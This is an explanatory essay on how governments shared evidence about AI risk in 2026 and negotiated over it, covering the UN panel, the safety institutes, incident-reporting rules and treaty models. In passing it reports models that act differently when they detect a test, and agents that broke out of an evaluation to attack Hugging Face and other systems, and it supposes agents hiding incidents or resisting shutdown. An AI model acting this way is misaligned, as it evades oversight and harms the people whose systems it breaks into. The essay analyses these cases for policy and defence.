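Two groups summarise the research on AI risk for governments, and neither tests AI systems itself. The older one writes the International AI Safety Report (2026), which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, more than 100 experts contribute, and Britain provides the secretariat. The group's advisers come from about 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the UN. The writers are asked to explain where and why experts disagree, under the procedures in the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety*.

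The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, is 220 pages long and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The team had already issued an update in October 2025 because AI was moving too fast for one report a year. The 2026 findings include that several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, which makes other findings from such tests less certain.

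The UN panel has a broader membership but started with weaker political support. The General Assembly created it without a vote in August 2025 (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). When the Assembly appointed the members, the United States demanded a vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). The United States said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies (Associated Press, *UN approves science panel on AI impact*). But the panel has no authority over anyone, since its members only summarise existing research and may not prescribe policy or cover military uses. Two of the 40 members are American and two are Chinese, and all serve as individuals.

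The UN's scientific panel on AI has little money of its own. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions (CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*). Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private American foundation, have contributed. The panel's report names these donors but not the amounts. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises this omission and the lack of published declarations of members' interests.

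The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. In September, ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, they issued a brief about it. In the summary of *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the members conclude that stopping the agents this time does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable ones. They don't predict a severe loss of control, but they don't treat their uncertainty about it as evidence of safety.

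The panel's co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel included only findings with broad scientific support (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026)). That makes its conclusions harder to attack but may also delay and soften them. Tucker and colleagues would prefer the panel to set out its disagreements, since its mandate includes documenting them.

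### The safety institutes

National safety institutes test AI systems. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and a year later ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, formed an international network. China is not a member. In the network's first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams ran the same tests on a model that Meta had published, and small differences in method changed the results. Governments need to resolve such differences before they argue about whether a model has crossed an agreed limit.

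In a late 2026 commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin put the British institute's yearly budget at nearly $90 million and the American one's at $15 million. Their British figure is consistent with the institute's own, £66 million a year (about $88 million). Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in 2024, so $15 million would be a modest increase.

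Britain spends about six times as much on its institute as the United States does, although British developers released only one notable model in 2025 and American developers released 59. This reverses the tendency Olson described, in which small members of a group leave large ones to pay for most of a shared good. Britain also gets private benefits from its spending, including early knowledge of foreign models and influence over how others test them. The gap in spending is probably smaller than these budgets suggest, because American national laboratories and intelligence agencies do related work that the institute's budget doesn't cover. Together the two institutes have about $105 million a year, while worldwide investment in AI in 2026 is on course to exceed the yearly output of one of the world's thirty largest economies, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026).

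Testers' access to AI models depends mostly on developers' goodwill. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American AI safety institute test models before release, and the British and American institutes then jointly tested one model from each company. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. Lee and Hedlin say that in China several ministries and agencies share the oversight of AI, and that many of the best testers work in private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models.

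### What the Singapore Consensus adds

Scientists from rival countries may find it easier to agree on which questions to research than on the answers. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, lists research priorities. It came out of a meeting that Singapore's government organised in May 2026, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and experts from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes.

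The priorities fall under assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling them after release and, new this year, preparing society for failures. A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. The group's only access to private models is what the companies' staff choose to describe. Its main claim is that research on managing AI's risks is often an "area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property.

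The contributors also write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Shared research won't prevent incidents like these, because developers already have the methods and need a stronger reason to use them.

### Reporting what went wrong

Incident reports record problems that have already occurred, whereas evaluations are used to find them in advance. Public databases compile these reports mostly from the news. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the OECD's count rose from about 400 incidents in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Some of that rise must come from greater press interest in AI, and journalists rarely hear of failures that companies keep private.

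Lee and Hedlin note that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, though some states have begun to require it. Older industries have had such rules for decades.

| | What triggers a report | Who receives it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft accident abroad | Death, serious injury, major damage or a missing aircraft | The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft | As soon as possible |
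| Nuclear accident | A radioactive release that may harm another country | Countries that may suffer from it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency | At once |
| Disease outbreak | A "yes" to two of four questions: is it serious, is it unusual, may it spread abroad, may it disrupt travel or trade | WHO | 24 hours after the country has assessed it |
| AI incident in California | Mainly injury or death after theft of a model or loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer dangerously | The state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
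| AI incident in New York, from 2027 | Serious safety incidents at large developers | State authorities | 72 hours |

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) proposes a common definition that would cover the theft of model weights, harmful cyberattacks by autonomous systems, the failure of biological safeguards, deception that gets around safety measures and significant loss of control. The article defends a reporting limit of about 72 hours as the practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health. Many routine safety reports in European aviation do follow that limit, but a radioactive leak or an outbreak calls for a much faster warning.

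What triggers a report and who receives it matter as much as the deadline. Under California's definition, an AI agent's break-in to a foreign government's website may not count as a reportable incident if nobody is hurt, unless the agent also deceived its developer. California's rules send reports to a California office even if the victim is in Australia, whereas the rules for aircraft accidents require that each country with a stake be notified. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after recording it internally. A duty to tell the victim's government within 72 hours would have cut that to three days.

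Companies also need a reason to admit near misses, especially when they may face lawsuits. In American aviation, airlines have to report accidents, but pilots and controllers may also send confidential accounts of their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives the fine for a mistake that was neither deliberate nor criminal if the pilot reports it within ten days. A similar system for AI might protect a company that reports an agent's harmless escape, while leaving it fully liable for damage to others.

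No reporting rule can rely entirely on those responsible to report their own accidents. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. A convention on early notification of nuclear accidents followed within five months. WHO can act on unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to confirm them. An AI body would need the same freedom to act on reports from victims, employees and independent researchers, since an outside laboratory first noticed some of the 2026 intrusions.

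Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, points to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as models, but warns that their practices may not be enough for AI agents that are hard to monitor. Unlike a plane crash, an incident involving an AI agent might go unnoticed because the agent concealed it, and a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed. This also limits the channel for AI incidents that China and the United States agreed on in September, because each government can pass on only what it learns from its own companies.

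### Where sharing breaks down

Companies hold most of the evidence about AI risk. Industry produced 51 of the most notable models of 2023 and universities 15, and over 70% of people with new doctorates in AI were going into industry by 2022 (*How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*). Companies have good reasons to guard details of their training methods, which rivals could copy, but this secrecy makes outside testing harder. For example, the UN panel describes detectors that use a model's internal signals to judge whether it is being honest. Outsiders can check such a detector on a private model only if the developer gives them access to those signals.

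Government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the panel. An institute that depends on a developer's consent may get the next model late, or not at all, if it publishes a damaging result. Compulsory access would remove that risk, and the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. Most countries have no such power over a foreign company. Governments can also cut off access. In June 2026 an American export-control order made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide for 18 days, according to Tucker and colleagues.

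National security also limits what countries can share. To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator must know how to build one, and that knowledge is secret. The UN panel expects security concerns to restrict access to the strongest models, and it treats chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate where it touches military matters. Allies can share secret findings with each other, which makes the findings a club good. Everyone else has to take the conclusions on trust, and a government that distrusts the tester will barely change its mind, as in the 14% example.

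Publishing some findings would help attackers. Software researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the maker perhaps 90 days to fix it before they publish. This works because the maker can fix the flaw. If researchers find that a published model gives good advice on making a pathogen more contagious, no fix is possible, and announcing the discovery tells people which model to download. Evaluators could publish their conclusion and general method but withhold the questions and answers, though fewer outsiders could then check the work.

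People also disagree about which risks deserve the effort. Tucker and colleagues ask why the UN panel put frontier AI and catastrophe ahead of the harms that existing systems already do. A commentary in IPS Journal makes the same complaint about the Security Council's meeting on AI in September, where nobody discussed inequality or jobs. Zeng and colleagues, a group led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, want countries to have equal access to AI's benefits and argue that export controls and "technological blockades" weaken cooperation on safety.

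Joint analysis is easiest to justify for a collapse that all countries would share, because each country can study national harms, such as those from its welfare software, by itself. But analysis of a national harm is also useful abroad. The UN panel cites a test in which translation software turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. Any hospital considering such software for another neglected language can learn from that test. Governments also have little reason to keep funding joint reports that cover none of their own problems.

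Tucker and colleagues suspect that the panel's emphasis reflects the research interests of its most prominent members. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. He is one of many contributors to each, and his prominence isn't evidence that he is wrong, but a sceptical government shouldn't count the three documents as three independent confirmations. Oweke reports in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel warns against relying on developers' own tests but bases many of its claims on them.

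### What agreed science did for the climate

Supporters of shared analysis often cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988, as an example. In 1995 its scientists found "a discernible human influence" on the climate, and by 2021 they called that influence unequivocal.

IPCC scientists write the reports, but government delegates approve the main summary line by line. This is slow, and a full cycle takes six or seven years. It also lets governments remove what they dislike, as in 2014, when they cut charts that grouped emissions by countries' income. The benefit is that governments find it awkward to deny what they have approved. The UN's AI panel can publish within weeks because its findings need no UN approval, but no government has endorsed them. Oweke, a former UN negotiator for developing countries, recalls that those countries wanted some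 channel for government guidance and that richer countries opposed it.

Scientific consensus has changed climate policy. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, fed into the UN climate convention of 1992. Its 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming helped persuade Britain and many other countries to promise net-zero emissions. Few governments now dispute the cause of global warming.

Agreement about the danger of climate change has not removed the reason to free ride. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990, and in January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC.

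Climate scientists were also slow to narrow their uncertainty. In 1979 American scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed it only in 2021, to between 2.5 and 4°C. If narrowing the range of possible danger points for AI took as long, the answer would probably come too late to use.

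Unlike climate scientists, who have only one planet to study, AI researchers can run the same model a thousand times, change one thing and run it again. A joint team with access to a model could probably find out within weeks whether its hacking ability passes an agreed limit, though it would have to repeat the tests for the next model. Tests of today's systems provide much less evidence about how capable a future system would have to be before people could no longer stop it.

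## International agreements on reducing AI risk

Even if every government trusted a joint test that found a rival's model dangerous, none of them could order the rival to stop. There is no world government to do so either, and countries mostly keep international agreements when breaking them would leave them worse off than keeping them. Negotiators can arrange this in several ways, but the results have varied widely. Countries gave up nearly all the chemicals they had promised to under the 1987 ozone treaty, while carbon dioxide emissions have kept rising under three climate treaties.

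### How an agreement holds without a world government

The simplest way to sustain an agreement is reciprocity, in which each country keeps its promise as long as the others keep theirs. Suppose a country gains 10 for every year that it secretly breaks a limit, and loses 30 when the others find out and abandon the limit too. If they find out after one year, the country is 20 worse off. If it hides the violation for four years, it is 10 better off. Reciprocity therefore depends on verification that detects violations quickly. It fails if a country can gain a permanent advantage by cheating before the others respond, as rivals fear could happen with superintelligence. It also works less well in large groups, because countries that abandon a limit to punish one cheat also hurt themselves.

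Trade measures penalise countries that free-ride. Suppose ten countries are considering a treaty that costs each member 4, and each member's effort is worth 1 to every country. Joining would leave a country 3 worse off, so none would join. Now suppose that trade between any two countries is worth 1 to each of them, and that members refuse to trade with outsiders. A country that joins when five others are members gains trade with those five but loses trade with the four outsiders, and ends up 2 worse off overall. Joining leaves it 2 better off if seven others are members, and 6 better off if all nine are. Countries therefore want to be in the treaty when more than six others are members, and out of it when fewer than six are.

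A minimum participation rule gets countries past that point. If this treaty takes effect only when eight countries have ratified it, a country can ratify early without risk, because it has no obligations until seven others have ratified too.

Payments bring in countries that would otherwise lose by joining. In the earlier example, an equal split of the cost would have charged China 2 for a benefit of 1.7, so an American payment of slightly more than 0.3 would have made the treaty worth signing for both countries.

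### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which screens out the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Governments signed a convention in Vienna in 1985 that committed them to little more than research and further talks. In Montreal two years later, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

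The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries, together responsible for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. It took effect in January 1989. Members then had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. South Korea, which depended on exports, joined in 1992. Poorer countries got ten extra years to make the cuts, but China and India held out until the richer members set up a fund in 1990 to pay the cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund has since committed more than $4 billion.

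Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and consumption of the chemicals it controls has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by around 2040.

The Montreal Protocol had an unusually easy start. American officials estimated that it would cost their country $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion even if it had cut CFCs alone, so it had no reason to free ride. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell the substitutes instead. The protocol's trade measures mattered most for countries that would have gained by staying out, and Barrett gives these measures much of the credit for how many countries joined.

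### The climate treaties

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level. The protocol also had a minimum participation rule, but the United States never ratified the agreement, and the other countries took until 2005 to meet the rule. The protocol had no trade measures. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. In 2011, Canada's emissions were far above its target, and its environment minister put the cost of complying at 14 billion Canadian dollars. Canada gave notice of its withdrawal that year and paid nothing.

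Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own climate targets and face no penalty for missing them. Almost every country joined, because joining committed it to so little. The United States left in 2020, came back in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

As with CFCs, a handful of companies supply frontier AI, and they depend on a few makers of chips and chip-making machines. But like fossil fuels, frontier AI is worth a great deal to the people who sell and use it, and developers have no harmless substitute that they could sell at the same profit.

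### An agency that governments have agreed to explore

The proposal with the most political support is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the Finnish president's office published on 21 September. President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre led it, and 22 political leaders initially signed it. They called on companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

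The statement the leaders signed stops short of endorsing a new agency, though supporters sometimes describe it that way. It is not binding, doesn't specify thresholds, and doesn't create a compulsory testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Nine more countries signed within weeks (The Independent Singapore, *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*), but the United States and China did not. At an online meeting in late October, leaders from 31 countries agreed that their experts would study possible international mechanisms (Cotidianul, *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate*).

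The agency would need the participation of the countries where frontier developers are based, because without access to laboratories in places like California and Beijing it would have little to inspect. Signatories without frontier developers can still bargain with access to their markets and, in the case of the Netherlands, Germany and a few others, with equipment for making chips.

### Shutting unsafe products out of the market

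Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that countries make access to their markets conditional on AI safety. Under their plan, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa would join the European Union in admitting only companies that accept testing before release and independent audits. Together they have about 2.3 billion people. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), who heads the American campaign group the Future of Life Institute, calls for every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also wants to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself.

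A coalition of countries doesn't need American or Chinese consent to require that AI models pass safety tests before release in its markets. A developer that wants Indian and European customers has to pass the tests wherever it is based, and passing them once makes the model safer for everybody. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal evaluation, so a test before release would have come too late. To cover such systems, the coalition would also have to make a company's market access depend on how it handles its unreleased models.

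Members of the coalition would also be tempted to drop their bans. Banning CFC imports does a country little harm because its factories can sell a substitute, but banning the best AI model leaves its hospitals and software firms with a worse one. Any member that quietly lifted its ban would get the better model. The United States may also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. A ban would also do little to keep people from using a model whose weights anyone can download.

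Countries can offer access as a reward as well as withhold it. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give some other countries access to advanced American models (News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026)). If the United States offered that access only to countries with adequate safety rules, the scheme would be something like the ozone fund, except that the United States could withdraw it at will.

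### A body that rates countries

Robert Trager of Oxford, a co-author of several of the race models, published the most detailed plan of the year in Foreign Affairs on 3 December. A Greek version is available as Trager (2026), *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("How to slow down the AI race"). He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI, so he proposes a standards body like those for aviation, shipping and money laundering. Those bodies assess how well governments regulate companies, but do not inspect the companies themselves.

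His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with one short paragraph in a summit declaration, and no parliament had to ratify a treaty. It puts countries with weak controls on a grey or black list, and banks then treat business with them as risky or avoid it. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards.

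An AI body could work in a similar way:

1. Governments found it at a summit and adopt common standards. These might rule out models that pose serious biological risks, make outside evaluation compulsory, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under close supervision and only if people can stop it.
2. The body reads each country's laws to see whether they meet the standards. It can also draw on data from the companies that rent out computing power, and on information that developers share directly.
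3. It certifies the countries that pass and names those that don't.
4. Members refuse to trade AI products and inputs with the countries it names. The Netherlands could withhold its chip-making machines, Germany its optical equipment, South Korea its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan the materials for making chips.

Trager thinks governments could set this up within months, and that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did. His argument relies on the same tipping point as the ten-country example.

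The FATF's record partly supports him. Staff at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP after it goes on the grey list. Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa, all signatories of the leaders' call, were put on the list and changed their laws to get off it. But in 2016 the FATF's own assessors gave the United States their lowest grade for its rules on identifying who really owns a company, and the United States never went on the list. Such pressure works best on countries that need the others more than the others need them. Dutch chip-making machines contain American parts, and the Netherlands relies on American protection, so it is hard to imagine the Dutch government refusing to supply the United States.

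Good laws may also hide bad practice. Between 2007 and 2015, about €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's largest bank, although Denmark and Estonia both had laws against money laundering. A body that mostly reviewed countries' laws would not have learned about the Medicare breach.

### Framework conventions and red lines

A framework convention sets out general aims and leaves the hard obligations to later agreements. The Vienna Convention led to the Montreal Protocol in two years, and the climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol in five. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. It needs only five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council members.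 But it exempts national defence, lets each government decide how to apply it to private companies, and has no penalties. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* says that all existing instruments, including this one, suffer from at least one of narrow scope, limited membership and a lack of enforcement.

The Council of Europe's AI convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and was not designed to prevent a collapse. At the General Assembly in September 2026, Singapore proposed a new framework convention and Türkiye proposed a UN convention, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*. Either would probably start with general duties that require little of countries. In the ozone talks, countries moved from such duties to real cuts once they had a cheap substitute for the chemicals involved, but AI negotiators have no comparable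 substitute.

Others would begin with a few prohibitions. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported in September 2025 that more than 200 prominent people wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, or things that nobody may do with AI. The campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, now has more than 300 prominent supporters. LaForge and Orr were still urging governments to prepare red lines for a summit in Geneva in June 2027, so the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

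The campaign's press release cites biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff after signing it. Talks on a worldwide cloning treaty ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration, though a European protocol does bind the countries that ratified it. Scientists have mostly avoided human cloning anyway because it is dangerous, widely despised and not very useful, whereas an AI that can improve itself could be extremely useful to whoever built it.

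| Agreement or proposal | Who has to take part | What others can check | What leaving costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Countries that use most of the CFCs | Reported production and trade, and the gases in the air | Trade with members in CFCs and some products |
| Kyoto Protocol | Industrial countries | Reported emissions | Nothing |
| Agency in the leaders' call | Countries with frontier developers | Undecided | Undecided |
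| Market-access coalition | Enough large markets to matter to developers | Test results and audits | A company loses customers; a government that leaves may gain |
| Trager's standards body | Suppliers of chips and equipment, and large markets | Laws, and data from computing companies | Chips, computing services and models from members |
| Council of Europe convention | Any five states, three of them Council members | Governments' own reports | Little beyond embarrassment |

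### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a safety pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. That is right as long as each side can see whether the other has applied the brakes.

Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, visit declared sites and can demand access at short notice. The blog Continuations suggests inspecting data centres and keeping similar accounts of advanced chips, which should be easier to track because they pass through only a few suppliers. Large training runs are hard to hide, since one that needs 30,000 chips for three months may draw some 40 megawatts of electricity, enough for a town. But the accounts would have to be very accurate. If the world had ten million such chips and inspectors could locate 99% of them, the missing 100,000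 would be enough for three of those runs at once.

Countries also tend to agree limits only on what they can count, and then compete in other ways. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, which satellites could see, and both then fitted several warheads to each missile. A limit on computing power would similarly push developers towards better algorithms. Counting chips would also not have detected the break-ins of 2026, because a few agents that get out of a test environment use very little computing power. Detecting such incidents requires someone to look inside the company. According to Regroup Playbook, leading laboratories have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as their staff, though there is no agreement yet on who should check the evaluators.

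Inspections of declared sites miss undeclared ones. Iraq had joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and accepted inspections, but inspectors learned how advanced its secret weapons programme was only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. Governments then gave the inspectors wider powers. With AI, the undeclared site might be a data centre that does ordinary work during the day.

### Where diplomacy stood in December 2026

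By early December governments had plenty of statements and new forums, and no binding agreement to limit frontier AI.

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told a UN summit there that agreement among the UN's 193 members was "almost impossible". After the dialogue, the Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* found many sets of principles but few institutions to carry them out.

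On 23 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. The day before the briefing, Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The following week he signed the White House accord with six technology companies. Under it, the companies accept internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. No law requires them to comply, and a company that withdraws risks only the president's disapproval.

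France organised a second declaration in November. Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warning of trouble and shut down systems that go wrong. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. In Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the text but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up.

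The United States and China have dealt mainly with each other. When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Trump made clear that the agreement wouldn't slow anything down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun and the governments were setting up the channel. He also said he expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

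Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). That would go further than Biden and Xi's 2024 promise to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the report of this agreement rests on one official's account of a conversation, and neither country has said how the other could check compliance.

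Three days before Trump and Xi met, the American government tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips through data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* adds that the Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, which leaves Trump less able to keep his promises. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

A warning channel is the part of an AI agreement most likely to last. If an American AI agent were out of control in Chinese networks, Beijing would want to know, and Washington would want Beijing to know that it wasn't an attack. Neither government gains much by staying silent, so the channel needs no penalties to work when relations are calm. But it could fail when they most need it. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives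 visited Taiwan. They agreed in November 2023 to restore it, but rarely used it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

Trager proposes that countries withhold chips from governments with poor safety rules. But the United States already withholds them from China to stay ahead, so Beijing will find it hard to believe that the next restriction is about safety.

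### Can smaller incidents do the work of a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House argue that durable rules tend to follow crises. The history of pandemics mostly supports this, and so does that of shipping, where the sinking of the Titanic led to the first international convention on safety at sea two years later. Nobody could revise the rules after a universal collapse, so countries have to learn from a smaller crisis.

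Countries have sometimes agreed to reduce a shared danger before it caused a disaster. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 killed very few people, yet within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and long before anyone could count the extra skin cancers. In these cases, either the danger frightened leaders personally or the remedy was cheap.

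The AI incidents of 2026 drew a quick response by diplomatic standards. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, and by late September the Security Council had heard from the companies and more than 20 leaders had signed a statement that cited agents breaking into real systems. But the international measures so far are voluntary, and only national governments such as Australia's are preparing binding law. The victims of the break-ins recovered so easily that most voters have no reason to remember what happened.

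Small incidents can also make governments complacent. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen hot gas damage the booster seals on earlier shuttle flights. The shuttles landed safely each time, and managers came to regard the damage as acceptable. Governments that watch developers catch one runaway agent after another may likewise conclude that someone will always catch the next one.

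The aviation industry learns more from small failures because it deliberately collects reports of them. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot scheme in October in which interested countries would share reports of serious AI failures and of near misses that did no harm. The scheme would cost little and could start without the United States or China, but most of the incidents worth reporting happen in those two countries.

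Governments could also agree in advance how to respond to an incident. For example, they might promise that if an agent outside a test environment resists shutdown for more than a day, every frontier developer will stop training stronger systems for 30 days while a joint team investigates. Neither the United States nor China knows whose system would do this first, so neither can tell whether the rule would favour its rival. After an incident they would know, and the country whose system had not resisted shutdown would want to keep training. The rule would give developers a strong reason to hide incidents, so it would need to protect employees who report them.

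### Cheating

In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the Montreal Protocol had banned, had been rising for about six years. Using data from measuring stations in South Korea and Japan, researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the gas to make insulating foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell by 2019. The cheating slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but the treaty remained in force.

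An AI agreement could tolerate less undetected cheating, because six years of it could decide the race and no instrument can detect an illegal training run by sampling the air in a neighbouring country. An agreement with imperfect inspections may still be better than an open race. If inspections had only a 70% chance of catching a secret project, some countries might still cheat, but those that would have raced openly out of fear would have less to fear. Limits could also be set low enough that a country slightly exceeding them would still be short of the danger point. The case for an agreement is weakest if a single small project, using hardware that inspectors can't distinguish from anybody else's, could cause the collapse.

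### Concentrated power

An organisation that could stop any dangerous AI project in the world would be very powerful, and somebody might capture it. The five states that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons still have them more than fifty years after it took effect. A limit on frontier AI could likewise make the present leaders' advantage permanent, and a government could use safety inspections as cover for spying on foreign companies. Some governments have used even the mild standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to harass charities in the name of fighting terrorist financing.

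Trager's plan avoids the worst of this by leaving enforcement to separate governments. This also makes it weaker, and some such trade-off is hard to avoid. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes moving part of the decision from governments and companies to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the laboratories. Such an assembly would be harder to corrupt than a panel of executives, but it would still depend on governments to carry out its decisions. By contrast, the UN's AI for Good Global Commission, launched in Geneva in July, includes heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Stokel-Walker reports complaints that it left out academics and campaign groups.

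### Fairness to poorer countries

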